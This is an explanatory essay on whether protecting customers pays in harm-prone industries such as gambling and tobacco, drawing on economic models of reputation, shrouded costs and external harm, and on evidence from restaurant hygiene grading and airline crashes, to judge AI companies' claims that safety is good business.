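# Does safety pay? Evidence from gambling, tobacco and social media, and what it predicts for AI developers

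## What does the claim that safety pays mean, and how can it be tested?

Some industries sell products that, when used as intended, harm a sizeable share of their customers or other people. Cigarettes are the clearest example, and online gambling is another. Many critics add social media, and some now add artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots. Executives and commentators in these harm-prone industries often argue that a firm earns more by protecting its customers than by exploiting them. This is the safety-pays claim. If it is true, competition will supply much of the protection that people want, and governments can do less. Otherwise, firms will protect customers only until doing so starts to cost them money, and any further protection will have to come from the law, the courts or managers willing to forgo profit.

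Conor Grant gave the gambling industry's version of this claim as head of the British and Irish division of Flutter Entertainment, the owner of Paddy Power and Betfair. "We don't want customers for 10 minutes; we want them for 10 years," Grant said in The Irish Times' *Paddy Power owner bets on safer gambling plans as regulation looms* (2022). Flutter had spent £93 million on safer gambling in the two countries the year before. Grant admitted to "some pain" but expected every competitor to have to follow. Kindred Group, an online operator now owned by FDJ United, aims to earn nothing from harmful gambling. It told a British parliamentary committee in February 2023 that everybody, including the industry, loses when a customer's gambling becomes harmful.

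Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar case. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, quotes him on the "synergies" between safety research and building models that businesses want to buy: "Businesses value trust and reliability." On the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Amodei warned that AI companies that know of dangers and keep quiet about them could end up like the cigarette companies. This warning is primarily moral, and it supports the claim that safety pays only if silence cost the cigarette companies money, which can't be assumed.

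### Weak and strong versions

These statements do not all mean the same thing. The weak version is that some protective measures raise a firm's profit. A protective measure is any change to a product or its sale that lowers harm, such as a loss limit, a content filter or a delayed release. This version is hard to deny, since a hospital that runs patient records through an AI model will pay extra for one that does not leak them. Amodei's "synergies" require only this weak version.

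The strong version of the claim is that protective firms outcompete exploitative ones. *Ethical Tech is Good for Business*, from the advocacy group the Ethical Tech Project, clearly takes this position, calling safety "a competitive advantage" and responsible AI the best business strategy. It relies on market data from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Menlo estimated that Anthropic's share of the business market for access to language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in late 2025, while OpenAI's fell to 27%. But Menlo credited Claude's skill at writing code as well as its control features, and Kahn found that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work better than rival models. When a product is both the safest and the best, we can't tell from its market share which quality buyers paid for.

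People easily move from the weak version of the claim to the strong one without noticing the difference. A casino may well profit from turning away the few customers who are likely to sue, but lose heavily if it turns away everyone it harms. A firm's first few safety measures tend to be cheap or even profitable, and the dispute is over whether the rest pay too.

A reputation for safety also differs from safety itself. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that some in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the risks to help Anthropic's business. Those critics concede, perhaps unintentionally, that talking about safety is good for business. Fortune (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that constant talk of danger increases the public's distrust of AI. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*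 (2026) announced a statement contrasting the company's safety branding with its attempt to build AI that improves itself. A fair test therefore has to classify firms by the safety measures each one took, when it took them, and what they cost.

### Profit this quarter and profit over decades

Most defenders of the claim accept that protecting users can cost money at first. *Ethical AI as a Market Differentiator*, an essay by the behavioural-science consultancy The Decision Lab, says that users may flock to unrestrained chatbots in the short term. It predicts that the companies behind these chatbots will lose out later because of lawsuits, staff departures and customers who tire of products that make them feel bad.

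Grant's slogan has the same structure, and simple arithmetic shows what it assumes. Suppose a gambler loses £1,000 a month and has to stop after a year. The firm takes in £12,000. A moderate customer who loses £50 a month for ten years brings in £6,000, half as much. Now suppose a loss limit turns the heavy gambler into someone who loses £150 a month for ten years. The firm takes in £18,000 from that gambler instead of £12,000, so the limit seems to pay. But money that arrives later is worth less to a firm. Discounted at 10% a year, the £18,000 is worth about £11,100 and the £12,000 about £10,900, which is almost the same. The slogan can be true, but it depends on how much faster the harmed customer was spending, how long the protected one stays and how heavily the firm's owners discount later income.

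The firm also has to survive until the reward arrives. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic was under heavy commercial pressure and made things "even harder for ourselves" with its safety work. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes his earlier remark that a company which sat on the sidelines would "lose and stop existing". Anthropic had already sat out on a small scale in 2022, when it held back its chatbot for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off an investment boom. Amodei told TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that the delay was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion by February 2026, so the delay did not ruin the company, though nobody can know what launching first would have been worth.

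### Who is hurt, and who notices

Whether a firm can profit from preventing a harm depends a good deal on who suffers it and whether that person can foresee it.

Competition punishes failures fairly well when they hurt the buyer at once. If an engineer asks a model for code and the code does not run, the engineer knows within minutes and can try another supplier. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that what set suppliers apart was whether the model did what the customer had asked.

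Buyers find it harder to punish a seller for harm that appears years later. A smoker who develops lung cancer at sixty may have started at twenty, and no single packet would have revealed the danger. Buyers learn about such harm from their own experience too late, so they depend on what other people disclose, and the seller has a motive to hide the product's costs or risks, a practice economists call shrouding.

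Other buyers can see the damage but keep buying because they have lost control over their use. The Irish Times (2025) described one such customer from a British regulator's investigation of Paddy Power and Betfair. The customer's longest session in a 17-day period lasted seven hours and 46 minutes and included more than 300 bets, worth £20,000 in total. In cases like this, revenue grows with the harm, so a firm that steps in pays for its checks and also loses the revenue from the bets.

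The last type is third-party harm, which falls on people who neither bought nor used the product, such as a gambler's family or the victims of a biological weapon built with a model's help. Buyers' own experience gives them no reason to pay for preventing this harm, and prevention may even make the product worse. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes new models for dangerous abilities, told CBS News that the capabilities needed for such a weapon are usually the same ones that help to make vaccines. The Decision Lab argues that companies become legally liable for these harms, and that insurers lack the capacity to cover the largest model providers. That may be true, but the incentive would then come from judges and juries, with customers playing little part.

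### Voluntary and compelled measures

A voluntary measure is one that no law, court or regulator required when the firm adopted it. Only voluntary measures really test the safety-pays claim, because when a firm acts alone, its rivals can take the customers who dislike the protection. If the firm gains anyway, that supports the claim. When a law binds every licensed firm, no licensed rival can attract those customers by offering less protection, so the outcome shows little about whether a firm would have gained by acting alone. British law required Flutter to ban betting with credit cards in Britain, but Flutter extended the ban to Ireland voluntarily.

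Measures that governments impose can still show how much safety costs firms. In 2019 the British government cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals, the electronic gambling machines in betting shops, from £100 to £2. Flutter's pre-tax profit for the first half of that year fell 24% to £81 million. Racing Post's *Responsible gambling key to our survival* lists the stake cut among the causes, along with higher taxes in Australia and Ireland and investment in the United States. If a forced measure lowers profit, that largely explains why firms had not adopted it voluntarily. A firm that acted alone would probably lose more, because its customers could switch to a competitor, unless the protection attracted new customers.

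Many cases fall between the two. Peter Jackson, Flutter's chief executive, said in 2019 that "no one has forced us" to stop advertising during live sport. But the five largest operators made that change together, so none of them gave the other four an advantage, and they made it under heavy public criticism. Flutter's later limits came while the British and Irish governments were preparing new gambling laws. A firm in that position may be securing milder regulation, which is a different benefit from winning customers. The analysts' cost estimate in Business Post's *Flutter’s planned self-regulation to cost company €100m* also combines the company's own plans with the effect of stricter rules.

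Both Grant and Amodei also ask for regulation, Grant because it creates a level playing field. A firm that expected to win customers by protecting them would have less need of a level playing field, and might prefer its rivals to stay careless. Asking for regulation may therefore suggest that a firm doubts safety pays by itself, but it doesn't establish this, because a firm can want rules for other reasons. For example, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of playing up dangers to get rules that it was best placed to meet.

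### The evidence and its weaknesses

Public statements are the weakest evidence. In 2022 Flutter described a monitoring system with 270 triggers that picked up changes in behaviour as well as losses, and that had prompted staff to step in over losses of less than €10. Yet the regulator found that, with the customer who had the £20,000 session, the company recognised the signs of harm only after a loss trigger. Internal company documents are better evidence because managers write them to make decisions rather than to persuade regulators. They show what a firm measured and what its managers believed. But they reach the public mainly through lawsuits and leaks, so lawyers and leakers choose which ones people see. Managers may also have been wrong to believe that a safety measure would cost money.

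The share of revenue that comes from harmed customers indicates how much a firm could lose by protecting them. Protection would cost little for a firm that gets 3% of its revenue from these customers, but could threaten one that gets half. The share depends on how a harmed customer is defined. Kindred reported that 3.3% of its revenue came from high-risk players in the last quarter of 2022, and contrasted this with critics' claims that a small group of customers supplies more than 80%. But Kindred uses its own software to identify high-risk players, so the figure leaves out heavy spenders whom the software classifies as safe. Even an accurate share would not show how much harmed customers would keep spending under a limit.

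A before-and-after comparison measures the same firm before and after a change. In one half of 2019, Flutter expanded its safer-gambling measures, and its revenue rose 18% while its profit fell by a quarter. Neither figure shows the effect of the measures, because American growth drove much of the revenue increase and taxes caused part of the fall in profit. The usual correction is to subtract the change over the same months at similar firms that did not adopt such measures. The more closely the firms match, the better this works.

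Event studies apply that idea to share prices. The researcher estimates how a share normally moves with the market, say *R* = *a* + *bM*, where *R* is the share's daily return, *M* is the market's, and *a* and *b* come from past data. The abnormal return on the day of some news is the actual return minus the predicted one, and the news may explain it. Flutter's shares rose 5.97% on the day of those half-year results. If the market rose 1% that day and the share usually moved one for one with it, the abnormal return was about 5%. But the announcement covered profits, American growth and safer gambling, and the method cannot separate their effects. It works only with a single piece of news that investors had not expected. Even then, it measures what investors predicted, which may differ from what happened, and it cannot be used for companies without traded shares.

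Selection effects can distort any comparison between groups, because the people or firms that adopt a measure may already have differed from the rest. Kindred told Parliament that players without bonuses can show a greater tendency towards harm than players with them. If an operator withholds bonuses from players it has already flagged as at risk, this pattern would appear even if bonuses cause harm, so it doesn't show that bonuses protect people.

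Experiments remove this problem. A platform can assign a filter to half its users at random, so that the two halves differ only by chance and by the filter. This is the best available evidence of cause and effect. But most experiments last only weeks and measure clicks or hours instead of profit. They also take place inside one company. They can therefore show that users spend less time with a safer product, but not whether those users would leave for a rival or come back a year later.

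### What would count as confirmation or refutation

The strong version predicts that a firm in a harm-prone industry will adopt a costly safety measure that no law requires. Over the following years, it will gain customers or profit relative to rivals that did not adopt the measure, and researchers will be able to rule out better products, luck and tax changes as the cause. The rivals will then copy the measure to win their customers back. A few such cases across different firms would strongly confirm this version, but a single case would support only the weak version.

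The claim is harder to test when companies copy each other's safety measures. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", which Fortune (2025) describes as companies competing to build safer systems. If that race happens, the leader loses its advantage as the others catch up, so equal profits at the end would not be evidence against the claim. The test therefore has to examine the period before the others copied, and whether they copied because they feared losing customers or because they feared a regulator.

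The claim that safety pays would be refuted if firms that protect their customers lost revenue to firms that don't, and weakened their protections once the cost showed up in their accounts, while exploitative firms stayed profitable for decades and changed only when the law forced them to. The strong version of the claim would also fail if protective firms survived but earned lower profits, though the market would still have room for a conscientious company.

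A test of whether safety pays needs a time limit, because a believer can always reply that the reward is still coming. Tobacco allows a long one, since researchers published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and four years of chatbots cannot settle a claim about decades, so most of the evidence about the long run has to come from older industries.

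## When should competition reward firms that protect customers?

In the standard economic explanation, the hope of repeat sales leads sellers to keep promises that buyers cannot check in advance and courts cannot easily enforce. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this motive is strong enough. Their answer is probably the best theoretical case for the claim that safety pays, and it also shows where the claim is likely to fail.

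### What a good name is worth

Klein and Leffler deliberately exclude from their model everything that might keep a firm honest except the threat of losing future sales. No court enforces contracts, and managers don't value honesty for its own sake. Buyers cannot judge a product's quality before buying it, but they share their experiences freely, so a firm that skimps on quality loses all its future sales to people who want more than the minimum.

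Even such perfect word of mouth isn't enough to keep firms honest. If competition has pushed the price of a good product down to what it costs to make, an honest firm earns nothing beyond its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. A firm that skimps makes at least one round of extra profit. Every firm would therefore skimp, and buyers who understood this would refuse to pay for anything above the lowest quality. Good products reach the market only if buyers keep paying more than the products cost to make, so that a trusted firm has future profits to lose. Klein and Leffler compare this extra payment to "protection money".

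The condition for honesty can be written as a formula. Let *π* be the yearly profit from a customer who trusts the firm, *g* the extra yearly profit from skimping, *r* the rate at which the firm discounts future income, and *T* the number of years before buyers find out. If discovery ends all profit, honesty pays when

*π*/*r* > ((*π* + *g*)/*r*) × (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*T*))

The left side is the value today of earning *π* every year forever, and the right side is the value today of earning the larger sum for *T* years and nothing afterwards.

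If a firm earns £10 a year from each customer and discounts at 10%, honesty is worth 10/0.1, or £100 per customer. Skimping adds £4 a year until buyers find out and leave, so skimping for *T* years is worth 140(1 − 1.1^(−*T*)). That is £53 if buyers find out after five years and £86 if they find out after ten. The two strategies are level at just over 13 years, and beyond that skimping is worth more. For a harm that takes 40 years to come to light, as some of the harm from cigarettes does, skimping is worth about £137.

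The 13-year break-even point depends a good deal on the assumptions and is not an estimate for any real industry. A firm that discounts at 20%, perhaps because it is short of cash, does better by skimping if discovery takes more than about seven years. At 5%, the break-even point is nearly 26 years. It also falls if many customers stay after discovery. If discovery costs the firm only half of its original profit, the break-even point at a 10% discount rate drops from 13 years to eight and a half.

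A firm can also influence *T* by hiding evidence. In the example, delaying discovery from year ten to year twenty raises the value of skimping from £86 to £119 per customer, so a firm that is already skimping would spend up to £33 per customer, in today's money, to keep the evidence hidden for those ten years. It would be doing so partly to protect the profit it earns from being trusted. A valuable reputation therefore gives a firm that has already done harm a reason to hide it, even though it also gives careful firms a reason to stay careful.

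Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers know which firm let them down. When buyers can't tell, they lose trust in the whole industry. If ten firms of equal size share the damage, the firm that caused it bears only about a tenth of it. Someone who lost their savings across six betting sites may well blame gambling in general, so a careful site would lose trust along with the careless ones.

The firm must also expect to stay in business. If everybody knew the date on which a firm would close, it would skimp on quality in its last year. Buyers would foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality that year. The firm would then have no reason to keep quality up the year before, and so on back to the start. Klein and Leffler note that trust can survive if nobody knows the date. They add that a growing firm needs a smaller price premium to stay honest, because it has more future sales to lose.

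### The price of trust

Buyers have to be willing to pay that premium, and it can be large. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, studied a market with many levels of quality. An earlier version, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the price at which a firm has no reason to skimp:

*p*(*q*) = *c*(*q*) + *r*(*c*(*q*) − *c*(*q*₀))

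Here *c*(*q*) is the cost of making a product of quality *q*, *q*₀ is the lowest quality the law allows, and *r* is the interest rate over the time buyers take to discover the quality of what they bought. The premium is the interest on the money the firm could save by cutting quality to *q*₀.

Suppose the lowest permitted quality costs £6 to make, a safer version costs £10, and the interest rate is 10% a year. If buyers discover the quality after one year, the safer version has to sell for £10.40. Plenty of buyers might pay that modest premium. If discovery takes 20 years, compound interest raises the required price to about £33, and most buyers would probably settle for the £6 version.

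Buyers may never observe some qualities of a product, and Shapiro gives safety features as an example. A car owner who never crashes learns little about the airbag. If buyers have only a one-in-ten chance of learning the truth in any year, the safer version must sell for £14, with a premium ten times as large as the one needed when buyers learn quickly.

Shapiro's model also shows how little a good reputation may earn. A new firm has to sell its £10 product for £6 until buyers learn how good it is, so it loses £4 on the first sale. After that it earns a premium of 40p a year, which is worth exactly £4 at 10% interest and so only repays what the firm spent on becoming trusted. Firms selling the lowest quality also break even, and both kinds stay in business, serving different buyers. Even when reputation works as it should in this model, protecting customers can pay for itself but doesn't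 drive careless firms out, which supports only the weak version of the safety-pays claim.

In this model, regulation can lower the premium buyers pay for quality they can trust. If the law raises the minimum to a quality that costs £8, skimping saves only £2 and the premium halves, from about £23 to £11.50 in the 20-year case. Buyers who wanted the cheapest version lose out, so Shapiro weighs their loss against the gain to everyone else. But the result suggests that market pressure and legal standards aren't simply substitutes, because a legal minimum can make it easier for firms to sell something better.

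### Why an honest rival may win nobody

All this assumes that customers who learn the truth will leave for a more honest firm. Gabaix and Laibson showed in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) that these customers may prefer to stay, even when honest firms can advertise for free.

Their example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests also buy extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. At first every guest is naive, meaning they do not think about the extras when they book, and each spends $20 on them. Hotels compete for these guests by cutting the advertised price to $80. Hilton takes in $100 per guest and breaks even.

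Now a rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and tells everyone about Hilton's charges. A guest who hears this learns that Hilton's extras are expensive but avoidable. The guest can bring a mobile phone and take a taxi, which takes about $10 worth of money and trouble. Staying at Hilton then comes to $90 in all, compared with $100 at Transparent, so the informed guest chooses Hilton. A guest who missed the message compares $80 with $100 and also chooses Hilton. Transparent gains neither guest and has only taught Hilton's customers to avoid the extra charges at Hilton's expense, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

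The result depends on how many customers are naive. If 80% of guests are naive, competition brings the room price to $84, because only those guests buy the extras. Naive guests pay $104 in total, informed guests have a total cost of $94, and Transparent still has to charge $100. Naive guests would save $4 by moving to Transparent, but once they understand why, they can save $10 by staying and avoiding the extras. If only half the guests are naive, the room price rises to $90 and an informed guest's total cost reaches $100, which is no better than Transparent's offer. In general, firms can keep hiding the charge when the naive share of customers exceeds *e*/*p̄*, where *e* is the cost of avoiding the extras and *p̄* is the most that firms can charge for them. In this example, the threshold is 10/20, or one half.

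Hidden costs of this kind are common. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer, although the ink used over a printer's life can cost ten times as much as the machine. In a British survey, half of bank customers had no information about their own bank's fees for common services.

A betting site could work in the same way. Heavy losses by gamblers who did not expect to lose control would pay for free bets and generous odds, and disciplined gamblers would collect the offers and stop. A rival with strict loss limits and no free bets would have little to offer the disciplined gamblers, and the others would not yet see why they needed limits. The analogy works less well for illness, because a hotel collects the $20 but a cigarette company collects nothing when a smoker falls ill. The cigarette company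 gains from hiding the risk by selling more and spending less on prevention.

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the hotel industry earns the same total profit whether hotels hide the charges or reveal them, because competition makes hotels return the hidden revenue through lower room prices. Low profits in an industry are therefore no sign that its firms treat customers well. A firm may only break even while exploiting its customers, and may lose money if it stops.

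### How worse products survive

Informed guests can avoid the hidden charge and still use the hotel, but with many harmful products the only way to avoid the cost is not to buy. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, analysed that case, assuming that the advertised price can't fall below a certain limit. For example, a credit card company can't profitably pay people to take its card, because the payment would attract people who never use it. Once the advertised price reaches the limit, firms can no longer give the hidden revenue back to customers through lower prices, so they keep it as profit.

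Any firm could still reveal the hidden cost and try to win the whole market, but whether it gains by doing so depends on how much the product is worth to customers and how many firms share the market. Suppose four equal firms give away a service that costs them £10 per customer to run, and later collect an unexpected £15 from each customer. Each firm makes £5 per customer on a quarter of the market, or £1.25 averaged over all customers in the market. If the service is worth £12 to customers, a firm that reveals the truth can charge just under £12, win everybody and make almost £2 on each. This is more than £1.25, so firms have a reason to reveal the cost, and the deception ends. With two firms instead of four, each already makes £2.50 per customer in the market, so both keep quiet.

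If the service costs £10 to supply but is worth only £9 to its customers, no firm can gain by telling the truth, because informed customers would pay at most £9. Adding more competitors doesn't change this, since they couldn't sell it honestly at a profit either. In this model, competition can expose deception when a product is worth more than it costs to supply, but a product worth less than that can stay on the market indefinitely.

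A better product does not necessarily help. Suppose an honest alternative costs £10 to supply, is worth £14 to customers, and sells at cost because many firms offer it, so customers gain £4 from buying it. No firm would then profit from exposing even the £12 service, because customers who learned the truth would all switch to the alternative, which earns no profit. Naive customers keep choosing the service because it looks free, and informed customers put no pressure on its sellers because they buy the alternative.

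Heidhues and colleagues found one exception that matters for the strong version of the claim. If one firm can supply the better product more cheaply than its rivals, it earns a margin on every customer it converts. It gains by revealing the truth when that margin is larger than its share of the profits from deception. In the example, a firm with a £2 advantage in the better product and a quarter of the deceptive sales would give up £1.25 to gain £2, while a firm that sells only the better product would give up nothing. But a firm with a small advantage will educate only a few people if educating them is expensive. Heidhues and colleagues cite Vanguard, an investment company that specialises in low-cost index funds, as a firm that makes limited attempts to educate people.

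### Does competition force firms to exploit mistakes?

The legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar took the argument furthest. In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (1999), they started from psychological research on predictable mistakes. For example, people tend to think they are less at risk than others, and they overrate their control over events. People also exaggerate some dangers, especially after vivid news reports, and Hanson and Kysar accept that the research cannot settle whether consumers underestimate risks overall.

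They argue that this hardly matters, because sellers can choose which mistakes to encourage. A seller gains when buyers think a product is safer than it is, so advertising, packaging and pricing will tend to push perceptions that way. Nobody in the company needs to have studied psychology for this to happen, because firms try different approaches, the ones that sell best spread, and eventually "only firms that capitalize on consumer cognitive anomalies survive". Cigarettes are the main case in Hanson and Kysar's companion article, *Some Evidence of Market Manipulation* (1999).

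One of Hanson and Kysar's examples suggests that visible safety measures can also mislead people. The economist Kip Viscusi had argued that child-resistant caps on medicines reduced poisonings less than expected because parents trusted the caps and took less care. Hanson and Kysar reply that if regulators can accidentally make people less careful, manufacturers can do it deliberately. A firm may therefore profit from a safety measure that reassures its customers more than it protects them.

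Hanson and Kysar's conclusion is too strong as a general rule. They argue from incentives and offer their examples of manipulation as illustrations, not firm predictions. Gabaix and Laibson's model has honest outcomes as well as deceptive ones, and Heidhues and colleagues found that competition tends to end deception when the product is good and there are many sellers. Hanson and Kysar do show convincingly that competition creates no general pressure towards honesty, because it favours whatever sells, and people's mistakes can sell a product as effectively as its merits.

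### Harm to people outside the sale

In the cases so far, the person harmed is also the buyer, so better information could in principle solve at least part of the problem. Information does much less when the harm falls on third parties, which economists call an external cost.

Suppose a protective measure adds £3 to the cost of a product, but spares the buyer harm worth £2 and other people harm worth £20. Society would gain £19. But a firm that adopts the measure has to charge £3 more for something its customers value at £2, so a selfish buyer will go to a competitor, even if they know everything about the product when buying it. Concern for its reputation won't make the firm adopt the measure either, since customers have no selfish reason to leave when they discover that it has been harming someone else. In principle the victims could pay the firm to be careful, but they are usually scattered,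 and many don't know they will be victims until they are harmed.

Some buyers care about harm to strangers. In this example, a buyer who gave a stranger's harm one-twentieth of the weight of their own would be just willing to pay the £3. Such concern might therefore support a market for the safer product when each purchase clearly prevents some harm. If a tenth of buyers feel this way, a firm can stay in business by selling them the safer product, but the other nine-tenths will keep buying the cheaper one and most of the harm will continue.

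Concern for others gives customers much less reason to pay for safety when one customer's choice barely changes the danger. If a terrorist needs only one careless supplier, a buyer who pays extra to use a careful one prevents almost nothing. Everyone might prefer that all suppliers be careful, yet each buyer might still reasonably decline to pay extra alone. Theory predicts that firms will do little to prevent this kind of harm unless a law, a court or their own principles make the victims' losses matter to them.

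### Repeat purchase, learning, ratings and warranties

One reply from defenders of markets is that firms that exploit their customers are being short-sighted. Gabaix and Laibson mention that Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff argued this about expensive extras in 2003, saying that firms would earn more by keeping charges low and gaining a good reputation. Repeat purchases can reward firms for treating customers well when customers notice the cost and can go elsewhere, but this effect is weaker when customers have lost control over their use of the product.

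Another reply is that customers learn. Gabaix and Laibson cite research showing that bank customers pay fewer of these fees the longer they have held their accounts. Learning also makes deception harder to sustain in their model. In the hotel example, firms could hide the charge if more than half of customers were naive. If customers face the charge twelve times, and naive ones pay it nine times before learning to avoid it, more than two-thirds must start out naive for firms to hide it.

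However, new naive customers keep arriving, experienced ones forget, and firms invent new charges to replace the ones people have learned to avoid. People can also learn from experience only when a mistake is small enough to survive and frequent enough to recognise, which is true of bank fees but not of lung cancer.

Ratings and reviews spread one customer's experience to others, which shortens *T*. If they brought discovery forward from 20 years to five in the earlier example, the value of skimping would fall from £119 to £53, below the £100 for honesty. But Klein and Leffler assumed perfect communication among buyers, and firms in their model still skimped unless being trusted was profitable. Ratings also record what users notice soon after buying. Someone enjoying a harmful product may give it five stars, and third parties are not usually asked to rate it.

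Warranties make the seller pay when something goes wrong. A firm with a safer product can offer one more cheaply than a careless rival, so buyers can treat the offer as evidence of safety. Shapiro regards warranties as important but imperfect, and gives the example of a washing machine guaranteed for one year that its buyer expects to last ten. Klein and Leffler add that writing and enforcing the terms is expensive, so buyers may still have to rely on the seller's reputation to trust the guarantee.

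Warranties are harder still to write when the customer's own behaviour affects the harm. If a betting company promised to refund ruinous losses, some customers would bet more recklessly, and the people most likely to ruin themselves would be the most eager to sign up. The company would do better to limit their losses in the first place, but that again raises the question of whether it can afford to.

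### The conditions under which safety pays

The weak version of the claim requires that a protective measure pay for itself. In theory, this depends on five conditions, though a cheap enough measure may pay even if some of them hold only partly.

- The harm falls mainly on the buyer, or on someone who can make the firm pay for it.
- The harm appears within a few years, and buyers can tell which firm caused it.
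- Customers who discover the harm are able to leave, and do.
- The firm earns a good margin from customers who trust it, and its owners are patient enough to value that income.
- Skimping adds little to profit. In particular, the firm does not depend on harmed customers for much of its revenue.

The strong version needs more, because a protective firm also has to take customers from exploitative ones. Two further conditions make this likely.

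- Most customers understand the hidden cost before they choose, or those who understand it cannot cheaply avoid it while enjoying the low advertised price.
- The protective firm has a better product that its rivals cannot soon match, and it earns little from the harmful one.

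## Where have buyers paid for safety?

Restaurants, airlines and carmakers provide some of the best evidence that safety pays. When they are unsafe, most of the harm falls on the customer, usually suddenly, and the firm earns nothing from it. Researchers can also measure how sales and share prices moved after people learned which firms were safe.

### Restaurants

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three evenings. Health inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but few customers knew the results. Within a month of the broadcasts, the county board voted to make restaurants display them. From 16 January 1998, inspectors issued a card at every visit, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

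Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used tax records to follow the revenue of thousands of these restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors came at random times, so restaurants still waiting for a card were a good comparison group for those that already had one. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C. For the average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year. This is unusually clean evidence that customers reward safety only when they can see it.

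Jin and Leslie had no figures for what the extra cleaning cost, so we can't tell from revenue alone whether it was profitable. But average scores rose by about 5%, which suggests that many owners thought an A was worth the effort. Some of the rise was probably due to lenient inspectors. After the cards were introduced, a suspiciously large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors sometimes overlooked a violation to spare a restaurant a B.

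Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Until then, their restaurants could choose whether to show the card. An A raised revenue by only 3.3% in these cities, and restaurants with lower grades did not do measurably worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers who saw no card assumed the restaurant had not been inspected yet. A restaurant with a C could therefore hide it without losing much business, which reduced the advantage of an A.

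The best-known result is Jin and Leslie's estimate that compulsory grade cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Officials and commentators have often cited it when other cities considered grading their restaurants. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. They found that a large salmonella outbreak, linked mainly to a single egg ranch, had struck Southern California shortly before the period that Jin and Leslie studied. Salmonella had been declining in Los Angeles since 1995, three years before the cards were introduced. In 1998 the rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California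 counties, they found the same apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

Jin and Leslie (2019) reply that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state, but accept that the fall is not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That could explain some of the fall after 1998, but not the decline that began before the cards existed. The salmonella outbreak is the more convincing explanation, so the 20% figure should not count as evidence for grading.

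Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue result and offer no evidence against it. Later work also supports the idea that diners respond to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study carried out with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online cut purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9%. But if the cards did little to prevent illness, customers in Los Angeles were paying for a grade that was less informative than they thought. *Fudging the Nudge*, which examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious weaknesses in how grading works in practice. In New York, for example, scores depended heavily on the inspector.

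Food poisoning is sudden and hurts the buyer, but it is hard to trace, because someone who falls ill on Thursday may not know whether to blame Tuesday's lunch or Wednesday's dinner. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean even without government help, although franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Hygiene still improved significantly when the county introduced hygiene grade cards, so reputation alone had left considerable room for improvement.

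### Airlines

Buyers should be more likely to punish unsafe firms in air travel than in other industries, because a plane crash is sudden and highly visible, and the public knows which airline was involved.

*Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) examined airline share prices after 56 fatal accidents between 1964 and 1987. It compared the 34 accidents caused by pilot error with the 22 in which the airline was not at fault. According to a review of the findings in *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), the airline's shares fell by about 1.6% on the first day after a pilot-error crash and 2.3% over two days, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. When the airline was not at fault, the fall was about half as large, and the estimate was very imprecise. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only airlines that are at fault, but Rose points out that the difference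 between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

Airlines carry insurance for the wrecked aircraft and for most claims by victims, so the fall in share prices after a crash mainly reflects profits that investors expect to lose later. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that higher insurance premiums cost about $10 million per crash, between a third and a half of the total loss. Insurers therefore imposed a good part of the penalty, and they are probably better than passengers at judging an airline's safety.

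Airline passengers return quickly after a crash. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found almost no loss of demand after crashes while the American government still regulated fares and routes. For 13 crashes after deregulation, they estimated a total loss of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, and the result was barely statistically significant. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, cites a larger effect in Taiwan, where airlines that had a crash lost about 22% of their monthly demand for two and a half months. Demand for the other airlines also fell, by 5%, which counts somewhat against the strong version of the claim that safety pays.

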